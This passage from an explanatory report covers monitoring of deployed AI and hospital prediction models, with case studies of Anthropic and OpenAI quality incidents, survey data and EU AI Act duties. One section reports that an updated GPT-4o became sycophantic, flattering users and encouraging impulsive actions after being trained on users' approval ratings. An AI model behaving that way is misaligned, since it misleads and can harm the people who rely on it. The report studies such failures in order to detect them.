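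The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the treatment prevents two in three deteriorations, but clinicians tire of the warnings and ignore half of them. Then 40 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 20, and the chart shows this harm as an improvement because the share of warnings that appear correct rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

Scoring the model only on untreated patients excludes outcomes altered by treatment, but a crude version of this remedy fails because most untreated patients are those the model rated as low risk. If clinicians treat 70 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen without regard to their condition, 58 of the 930 untreated patients deteriorate, or 6.2 per cent. If clinicians later treat 90, the rate falls to 5.1 per cent (46 of 910) solely because they trust the model more.

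Comparing only flagged patients who went untreated avoids this. In that group, 60 per cent deteriorate in both periods, as expected if the model has not changed. The comparison assumes that, among patients with the same predicted risk, those who went untreated were no healthier than the rest. In practice, a doctor may withhold treatment from a flagged patient who looks well, and perhaps only 30 per cent of such patients deteriorate. That figure misstates the model's accuracy, but it can still serve as a baseline for detecting change if doctors keep deciding whom to treat in the same way. The hospital therefore has to record who received treatment and, ideally, why.

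The hospital could avoid that assumption by withholding some warnings at random, but more patients would deteriorate. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the share of correct warnings had fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, it would need about 380 untreated flagged patients in each window. If the model had not changed, around 230 of them would deteriorate, and the treatment, which prevents two in three cases, would have spared about 150. Few hospitals could justify withholding a treatment known to work. A safer way to get a baseline is to run the model before release without showing clinicians its warnings, so that they cannot act on them.

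After release, staff can look for labels that the treatment cannot alter. A blood sample taken at the time of the warning may show whether an infection was already present, and a clinician can review the record and judge whether the warning was justified on the facts then available. Counting deteriorations among all patients, alongside measuring the model's accuracy, also helps. In the second row of the table, the total falls from 100 to 60 while the share of correct warnings drops from 60 to 20 per cent. Other improvements in care could produce the same fall in the total, so the count alone cannot show that the model helped, but it would give staff a reason not to read the drop in accuracy as a failure.

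## Case reports of suspected faults, confirmed or missed

A company that investigates its own AI service has advantages over an outside researcher. It knows what it changed and when, it can often see which machine produced an answer, and it can undo a change to see whether a fault goes away. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several such investigations. Three of these accounts describe in some detail how staff traced complaints about a model's answers to a cause or a likely cause.

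### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and staff did not investigate until late August. They found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

A routing error sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave very unlikely tokens a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers. A rewrite of the code that selects each token exposed an old bug in a compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions). The bug sometimes caused the code to skip the most likely token.

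| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25–26 August | The misconfiguration and the new token-selection code go live |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests across servers worsens the routing error; complaints spike |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
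| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and reverses the token-selection change for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the token-selection change for Claude Opus 3 |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its full account |

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some of these users had many misrouted messages, because the system tended to send a user's next request to the same server as the last one. Complaints conflicted because other users had no misrouted messages at all.

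Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users. The evaluations did not show the decline that users described, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A mistake that the model later corrected would not show up in a benchmark that scores only the finished program, but a programmer watching the model work would notice it. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

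The strength of the evidence differs between the bugs and, for one bug, between models. Anthropic could count the misrouted requests. It observed the token-selection bug directly in Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 it relied on user reports that were consistent with the same bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its account gives no figure for how much worse the affected answers were.

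Anthropic's earlier notice, *Model output quality* (2025), was less complete. On 9 September, it listed two bugs as resolved, while the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company found that one of the two bugs had also affected Opus 3.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

The second investigation concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the product. The model's weights had not changed, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

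| Change | In effect in 2026 | Result | What internal checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers | Slightly lower performance, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | Nothing; the bug passed code reviews and automated tests |
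| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Staff started to investigate in early March, but at first neither their own use of the tool nor their evaluations reproduced the problems users described. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

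Anthropic staff found the length instruction's effect through a broader set of evaluations. They removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not give the size of that evaluation or the number of others that showed no drop. These details matter because a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance. If scores fell from 80 to 77 per cent, a two-sample test would need about 2,900 answers from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the same drop.

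The lower reasoning default was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic knew before release that it would reduce quality and judged the loss worth the gain in speed. The company reversed the decision when users disagreed. Since the cause and general effect of the change were already known, the complaints were mostly evidence about whether it was acceptable, which is one of the five claims that monitoring may have to support.

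### An update to GPT-4o that tested well

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after pre-release tests favoured the new version. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

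OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, had generally looked good. So had an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group of users given the new version with that of users on the old one. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy to check their impression against. The company released the model because the users in the test seemed to like it.

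The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a test based on those ratings.

Rolling back the update showed that it had caused the problem, but not which part of it was responsible. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it said more cautiously that this was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but *may* have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI published no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, and no count of people harmed.

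OpenAI's update reached every user of the model at once, and the company identified this problem within days. Anthropic took about a month to fix its routing error, which at first affected fewer than one request in 100.

### Confirmation as a procedure

Neither company presents its work as a standard procedure, but the steps that produced results fit into a sequence:

1. Reproduce the fault. Run the reported input again with the version, settings and hardware that the user had.
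2. Rule out a fault in the monitor. Check that the records are complete and that the test conditions have stayed the same.
3. Split the traffic by hardware platform, model, software version and type of user, and look for a group in which the problem is concentrated.
4. Match the onset to the change log. List everything that changed for that group shortly before the problem began.
5. Remove the suspected changes one at a time and repeat the test after each removal.
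6. Measure the effect, meaning how many requests the fault touched and how much worse the answers were.

Reproducing a fault is strong evidence that it exists, but failing to reproduce it proves little. Anthropic's compiler bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. If a fault appears in one run in 100, staff who try 50 times will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. They may also be testing a different product from the one customers use. When users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, complained of a decline in autumn 2025, the company moved all its employees to the same set-up as outside customers. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team also removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off, to reduce the number of differences it had to consider.

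Monitoring can itself create an apparent decline. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one model on one set of programming tasks and varied only the computing resources, such as memory, available to each task. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the strictest and the most generous limits. An evaluation team that moved its tests to machines with tighter limits could therefore record a larger drop than the one that led Anthropic to withdraw its length instruction.

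Users' own measurements can have similar faults. During the Claude Code complaints, one user analysed saved logs and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about 67 per cent shorter by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a recent change had hidden the reasoning from the display and from locally saved logs without reducing it, and that this had probably affected the analysis. That was a reasonable objection to the measurement, but it did not show that the user was wrong about quality. Cherny also acknowledged two changes to how long the model reasoned, one of which Anthropic later reversed. When he replied, the company had not yet announced the deletion bug.

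OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found out why the company's models had begun to mention goblins in their metaphors. Staff split traffic by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest. This was a clue, but it left other explanations open, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. Training records gave stronger evidence. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets staff examined, a reward signal designed for that personality had favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over outputs for the same task that did not.

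A change log helps only if it includes changes that nobody expects to affect quality. Complaints to Anthropic spiked on 29 August 2025, the day of the change that worsened the routing error, but staff did not connect the two at first because the change was standard. When changes are frequent, some will also coincide with the start of a problem by chance. If a company makes five changes a day and can date the onset only to a three-day window, it has 15 candidates. The Codex team re-examined more than 100 code changes in one part of its system and found that two extra line breaks had been added to the text sent to the model, but further analysis indicated that they made no difference.

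Removing changes one at a time can mislead staff when the changes interact. Suppose two additions to a system prompt do harm only together. Removing either one fixes the problem, so the one staff remove first looks like the sole cause. If each does the same harm alone, removing either one leaves the problem in place, so neither appears to be a cause. Staff can detect such interactions by also testing pairs of changes, but ten changes make 45 pairs. Anthropic reports that its length instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes did harm in the GPT-4o update.

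Some effects also outlast their cause. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in the model then in use. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, because the pattern had spread through training data and GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause.

A company can identify causes more easily if it first releases a change to a small group and compares that group with everyone else, which engineers call canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the aim as detecting bad releases with high confidence and passing good ones without false alarms. Anthropic used such groups in 2025, and OpenAI's A/B test was a similar comparison. If the comparison group is suitable, the company can attribute any difference beyond chance to the change. But the comparison can reveal only faults that affect the chosen measure.

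### How dilution hides a fault

Measuring the average quality of all answers is an inefficient way to find a fault that touches few of them. The routing error provides a worked example, although the quality scores here are assumptions because Anthropic published none. Say that graders accept 90 per cent of normal answers and 80 per cent of answers from the wrong servers. If the fault affects a share f of requests, the average score falls by

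f × (90 − 80) percentage points.

At 0.8 per cent of traffic, the fall is 0.08 points, from 90 to 89.92 per cent. At 16 per cent it is 1.6 points, from 90 to 88.4. The sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates gives the number of graded answers needed for a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power:

| What staff compare | Change in score | Graded answers per window |
|---|---|---|
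| All requests, with the fault in 0.8% | 90% to 89.92% | about 2.2 million |
| All requests, with the fault in 16% | 90% to 88.4% | about 5,900 |
| Only requests that go to the wrong servers, against normal ones | 90% to 80% | about 200 |

A fault that becomes 20 times more common can therefore be detected with nearly 400 times fewer answers. The table may still overstate the monitor's performance, because the 16 per cent figure applies to a single hour. A monitor that needed a whole day to collect 5,900 grades would have measured a smaller average effect.

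Splitting traffic helps because it removes the unaffected requests, so the measured fall within the affected group is the full 10 points. Website experiments have the same problem. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including users whom an experiment never affected dilutes the measured effect, and recommends analysing only those it reached. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) points out that finding the affected cases can itself take substantial resources. For a routing error it should take few once somebody thinks of it, provided that the logs record which server handled each request. For the compiler bug, no comparable record would have shown which answers were damaged.

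Even a rough split can help. If staff separate requests by hardware and the fault affects a tenth of the requests on one type of chip, the average for that chip falls by 1 point, and about 14,700 graded answers per window are enough to detect the fault. Finer splits require a Bonferroni correction for the extra tests. With 100 groups and this correction, detecting a fault that affects every request in one group takes about 470 graded answers from that group. Grading 470 in each of the 100 groups would take 47,000 per window, which is a lot but far fewer than 2.2 million.

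If an evaluation runs on separate servers and never reaches the faulty machines, the affected share is zero and no number of answers will reveal the fault. Anthropic responded to the 2025 case partly by promising to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### User reports as evidence

User complaints can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. They can also reveal faults that barely change the company's overall average, because a person whose requests keep going to a faulty server gets one poor answer after another. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

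*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In other cloud services, people reported 13.7 per cent. Human reports were less often false alarms (6.6 per cent) than reports from monitors (11.0 per cent). These false alarm figures are shares of reports, so they are not comparable with a detector's false alarm rate.

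The Microsoft figures apply to incidents in the company's official tracking system and provide little information about complaints on social media. Most of the serious incidents the researchers classified involved slow or failing services or failed deployments, and only 14.5 per cent involved faulty outputs. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may partly explain why their monitoring was immature.

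Complaints in general are much noisier. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison found one of Anthropic's 2025 faults notable because complaints of declining quality so often turn out to be unfounded. Complaints rise when a product gains users, even if each user is as satisfied as before. One popular complaint can prompt many more, and people who expect a decline may notice mistakes they would once have ignored.

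Dilution also affects the number of complaints. A service might normally receive 100 complaints a day, with a random variation of about 10, and have a fault that makes affected users ten times as likely to complain. If the fault reaches 0.8 per cent of users, it adds about seven complaints a day, which is within the normal variation. At 16 per cent it adds 144. This resembles the 2025 case, in which the reports did not stand out at first but later became unmistakable. A CUSUM chart would take about 17 days on average to detect the extra seven if complaints were independent, but they rarely are.

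Complaints can be more useful when companies attach technical details to them. The Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and staff were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. User retention data partly supported this finding, and the team removed those machines. Reports of answers that switched language mid-sentence led the team to a bug that had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

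The GPT-4o update showed that positive feedback should be treated with more caution. People can usually tell when a program fails to run, but they may be pleased with flattering support for a bad decision.

### A fault that an investigation missed

The Codex team concluded on 31 October 2025 that the complaints had no single large cause, but came from a combination of smaller bugs and changes in how people used the tool. A user called johnzfitch later found another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch reports that a security measure released on 1 October had stopped Codex from passing certain settings to the programs it started on a user's computer. Without those settings, some programs could not find the software libraries that made them fast. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to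 reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed that the fault had caused slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked the user.

The October investigation compared every version of the Codex command-line tool from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the fault arrived in 0.43.0, but did not reveal it. The most likely reason is that the slowdown occurred only on computers with particular arrangements of libraries, which the test machines probably lacked. Nobody has shown how many of the autumn's complaints the fault caused.

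### How far case reports can be trusted

These accounts come from the companies that sold the products, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying logs. Anthropic's admission that its evaluations failed to detect faults is fairly credible, because the company had little to gain from making it. Its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand is less credible, since it serves the company's interests and the published evidence does not test it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that many users suspected a shortage of computing power, and that company executives had earlier presented the changes as responses to feedback and attempts to reduce delays.

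Outside measurements have not settled how large the 2026 decline was. Nolan reports that the head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality. Another firm found security flaws in 52 per cent of tasks completed by Opus 4.7, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. These results are compatible, because the second compares two models and cannot show whether Claude Code became worse between March and April. The 47 per cent figure is also not comparable with Anthropic's 3 per cent, which measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

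Published cases also exaggerate how often users find faults before monitors do, because companies have most reason to publish a long explanation when customers have already noticed a problem. If an automated monitor catches a fault within minutes, there may be no public account. At Microsoft, where the researchers could use internal incident records, monitors reported 61.7 per cent of generative AI incidents.

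The three main cases, from two companies, can show that a fault may pass good evaluations and a favourable A/B test, because one example is enough to show this. They cannot show what share of faults monitoring catches, because that calculation requires the total number of faults, including those that neither staff nor users ever found. For 100 days, any count based on OpenAI's own reports would have missed the slowdown in Codex.

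## Surveys of practice and the legal duty to monitor

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ large engineering teams, most organisations that use AI cannot inspect every part of the services they run. Workshops, literature reviews and questionnaires give some idea of what those organisations manage to monitor. The European Union (EU) has made monitoring a legal duty for suppliers of some AI systems.

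### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues drew on three online workshops, held by NIST in April and May 2025, for their report sorting monitoring into six categories. One brought together 33 experts from federal agencies, and another 26 from universities, companies and civil society. The third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. That makes 216 in total, although the report elsewhere gives more than 250. Rao and colleagues thank about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten agencies. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

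Attendees often did not know what to measure or which results should worry them. They lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Choosing measures is difficult partly because good ones depend on how a system is used. One attendee explained that their organisation could not build a single monitoring platform because each application calculated its metrics differently.

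Even with an agreed measure, the data may be missing. Labels arrive late or never, or cost too much. Logs are scattered across the many machines and services that handle a request, so staff struggle to reconstruct what happened. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see. User feedback does not replace the missing data because, as one attendee put it, pop-up surveys get ignored or attract only unhappy people.

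Attendees also did not describe a settled plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly. They asked who should investigate, who could act on a finding and who was responsible for fixing the problem. Even a good detector has little value in an organisation that cannot answer those questions.

Leest and colleagues found similar complaints in published interviews and case studies. Engineers often set alarm rules by personal judgment, such as a warning whenever the share of premium accounts moves by more than ten per cent, and record the reason only in a chat message or private notes. Badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that staff stop paying attention to them. Each alert also takes work to explain. In one of the review's examples, a drop in younger users' page visits triggers an alert on a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. If a marketing campaign for older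 shoppers has changed the mix of visitors, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger users away, the model needs retraining, and if a change in the data format has corrupted the count, the data needs repair.

### What the workshops leave unmeasured

The NIST workshops document problems that practitioners face, but not how common each one is. In the two smaller workshops, only one of the six questions was about what people were already monitoring. The others were mostly about gaps, barriers and concerns, so an organisation whose monitoring worked well had little reason to say so. In the large workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems. Attendees could choose more than one role, but people who run AI systems for a living were probably a minority.

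Rao and colleagues count remarks by category and find that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. They cautiously suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. That is plausible, but one talkative group could produce the same pattern, because remarks from the same breakout room are not independent reports. A survey would need about 385 randomly chosen organisations to estimate the share with a given problem to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A larger workshop would not be a substitute if its attendees were still self-selected.

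Literature reviews can count publications, but not organisations. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works on the subject: 100 formal studies and 36 pieces of grey literature, such as blogs and company white papers. Model performance and drift received much more attention than the responsible use of AI, which includes fairness, and had more mature monitoring tools. Automated tools that users could adapt to their own needs were scarce.

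Naveed and colleagues also note that operators often track changes in inputs or predictions as a stand-in for accuracy because they have no labels. The Ontario X-ray study showed how that can mislead. The review shows that writers on monitoring recognise the lack of labels as a problem, but it cannot show how many organisations have that problem. Vendors who publish white papers also have an interest in problems that their products address.

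### What US hospitals report

Hospitals are the most thoroughly surveyed group. The American Hospital Association sends an information technology questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks for the person who knows the subject best, typically the chief information officer, to answer it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), from the US health department's technology policy office, analyses the replies. In 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals responded, or 51 per cent of those eligible. An estimated 71 per cent used predictive AI connected to their patient records, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Predictive AI here includes traditional statistical models as well as machine learning, and its uses range from predicting deterioration to scheduling.

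The 1,587 hospitals that used such models reported how many of them they had checked:

| Activity, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluation for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after the model went into use | 58% | 20% | 18% |

According to the published figure, 79 per cent of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after introducing them (the table's figures give 78 because of rounding). Only about 3 per cent seem to have answered that they did not. More troublingly, in 18 per cent of hospitals the person best informed about information technology did not know whether anyone was checking the models. One possible reason is that somebody else is responsible for the work. Only 41 per cent of hospitals listed IT staff among those accountable for evaluating AI,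 compared with 66 per cent that listed a special committee and 60 per cent that listed heads of departments. Three-quarters named more than one accountable party, which may bring in more expertise but also makes it easier for each party to assume that another is monitoring the models.

The survey item covered "evaluation or monitoring", so the 79 per cent can include hospitals that checked a model once, a month after installation, as well as hospitals that plot its error rate every week. Only the weekly tracking could detect drift. The published percentages also do not separate hospitals that compared predictions with outcomes from those that monitored only the inputs. The item was new in 2024, so it cannot show a trend.

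An earlier analysis of the same questionnaire reports lower figures for 2023, probably because the two teams counted partial coverage differently. Nong and colleagues used answers from 2,425 hospitals and found, according to the University of Minnesota, that about 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent evaluated them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, which MedTech Dive specifies meant evaluation with the hospital's own data. Chang and colleagues report 80 and 73 per cent for the same year. If only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models count, these figures fall to 63 and 44 per cent, almost exactly those of Nong and colleagues. Comparing the earlier 61 per cent with the later 82 per cent would therefore suggest that accuracy evaluation rose by 21 points in a year. On the stricter count, it rose by 8 points, from 63 to 71 per cent, and bias evaluation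 rose by 13 points, from 44 to 57 per cent.

All these figures are self-reported, and half of the hospitals did not reply. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, region, ownership and similar characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not reply because nobody there keeps track of their models. Resources also matter, as large hospitals and members of hospital groups more often evaluated models locally. Only 37 per cent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 per cent of group members. The 1,587 answers represent fewer than 1,587 separate decisions, because a group can adopt one policy for all its hospitals.

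The Reserve Bank of India (2025), a financial regulator, ran two surveys for a report it commissioned on responsible AI in finance. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co., the surveys covered banks, other lenders and financial technology companies, and asked about AI adoption and its difficulties. A regulator can reach firms that would ignore an academic questionnaire. But a bank describing its controls to its supervisor has a stronger reason than a hospital to make them sound good, so its answers need checking against records.

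The hospital figures suggest that monitoring is widespread, and the NIST workshops suggest that practitioners struggle with it. Both can be true because the questionnaire measured how much monitoring hospitals do, not how well they do it. A hospital can truthfully report that it monitors most of its models even if it has no agreed threshold and no plan for responding to an alarm. The two sources also concern different systems, since the NIST report focuses on generative AI, where labels are harder to obtain than for a model that predicts readmission.

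### What Article 72 requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer.

A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The second is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment. Those laws include the ones on medical devices. The mammogram model would probably qualify as a medical device. Its supplier would have to monitor it, and the hospital would be the deployer. A chatbot that only answered questions about appointments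 would probably fall outside the duty to monitor.

The text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, on the European Commission's official site, sets out the provider's tasks:

- Set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks.
- Actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources.
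- Use the data to evaluate whether the system continuously complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- Where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.
- Write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation.

The third task is broader than drift detection because the requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An accuracy chart for the mammogram model would address only the accuracy requirement. To check human oversight, the supplier might also need to know how often radiologists overrule the model and whether they have time to do so. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement deployers.

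Providers that already monitor a product under another EU law, such as medical device law, may build the new elements into their existing system if doing so protects people equally well. Banks and insurers may do the same for some of their systems.

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. As part of it, they must analyse the monitoring data for risks they had not foreseen, adopt measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a scanner update tripled recalls, for example, the mammogram model's supplier would add scanner updates to its list of risks. It might then recalibrate the threshold for each scanner version and ask hospitals to report updates before installing them. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of a monitoring system is to identify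 any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a provider that collected data and never acted on it would defeat that purpose. Providers have a separate obligation to report serious incidents to the authorities.

### When the duty applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the regime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. It produces this calendar:

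| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, which Article 72 keeps |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if the systems were on the market before the rules started |

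The monitoring duty in the first row has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, but it did not name Article 72, which is in another chapter. Because the duty concerns only high-risk systems and their compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, the most sensible reading is that it has little practical effect until the postponed sections start. AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* likewise gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for high-risk systems.

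Many systems will fall outside the duty for longer. A high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. The amendment extends this exemption to every system of the same type and model. If a supplier sells one copy of a mammogram model in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies to private clinics for years without coming under Article 72, although medical device law would still apply.

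This exemption favours models that nobody updates, but drift can make a model less accurate even when its design has not changed.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, including a list of the elements they must contain, by 2 February 2026. The amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The amendment's preamble describes this template as voluntary. Providers of Annex III systems may therefore see it only three months before their obligations begin.

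The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is consistent with practitioners telling NIST that good monitoring depends heavily on how a system is used. But a voluntary template does less to address the other complaint, the lack of common standards, because two providers of similar models may submit plans that are hard to compare.

### How the duty fits what organisations can do

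Article 72 addresses some of the difficulties that practitioners describe. Workshop attendees asked who should monitor, and the Act makes the provider responsible. They also complained that customers would not pay for monitoring and that developers had little incentive to offer it. The legal duty is backed by fines, which give providers a reason to monitor even when customers will not pay for it.

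The supplier can also pool evidence that no single user has. Suppose 50 hospitals each check 200 of the mammogram model's results a month and send them to the supplier. The supplier then has 10,000 labelled cases a month, more than the roughly 8,200 needed to detect a rise in errors from 5 to 6 per cent across all hospitals with 80 per cent power. One hospital would need 41 months to collect 8,200 cases for a single window.

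But an overall figure can hide a local fault, as it did with Anthropic's routing error. If a new scanner doubled errors at one hospital from 5 to 10 per cent, the supplier would need about 750,000 cases per window to notice it in the average for all 50 hospitals. About 430 cases from that hospital alone would be enough for a single test, though the supplier would need more from each hospital if it tested all 50. A monitoring plan should therefore state how the supplier will divide the data. Article 72 does not require this, and it sets no minimum sample, false alarm rate or detection power, so a provider could follow a documented plan and still have little chance of noticing a serious decline.

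The example also assumes that the hospitals have labels and share them. Article 72 lets providers use deployers' data but does not oblige deployers to supply any. Elsewhere, the Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant, but the two may disagree about what is relevant. Rao and colleagues also report legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a provider may have promised business customers to keep their information private.

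Evidence about a deployed model is often split between the supplier, which knows when it changed the software, and the hospital, which knows what happened to the patients. This division is common in the US, where 80 per cent of surveyed hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. EU law does not govern how US hospitals use AI, and European hospitals may be better or worse organised. But if they are similar, when a supplier asks its customers for performance data, the best-informed person in nearly one hospital in five will not know whether anyone has collected it.

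## Why validation remains a separate task

Even if every hospital sends the mammogram model's supplier complete figures and the error rate stays level for a year, the supplier doesn't know whether the model was good enough to begin with. Drift detection compares a system with its own past, so a system that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases on its first day and still is today shows no drift.

Write e_0 for the error rate in the baseline period and e_t for the rate later. A drift detector estimates the difference

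D = e_t − e_0,

which is zero for a system that is always wrong in 5 per cent of cases and also zero for one that is always wrong in 30 per cent. More data only makes the estimate of zero more precise. Staff who have labels can look at e_0 itself, but they can call 30 per cent too high only if they have a limit to compare it with, and the chart doesn't supply one.

A limit on the acceptable error rate makes it easy to identify a system that performs poorly. If a hospital accepts errors in at most 10 per cent of cases, and 30 of 100 randomly chosen cases are wrong, the observed error rate is nearly seven standard errors above the limit. Further decline is also harder to detect in a poor system, because measured error rates vary more by chance when they are nearer to 50 per cent. Detecting a rise from 30 to 31 per cent takes about 33,000 labelled cases per window, four times as many as detecting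 a rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

Validation means showing, with evidence gathered for that purpose, that a system is fit for its intended use. US hospitals learned how important validation is from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

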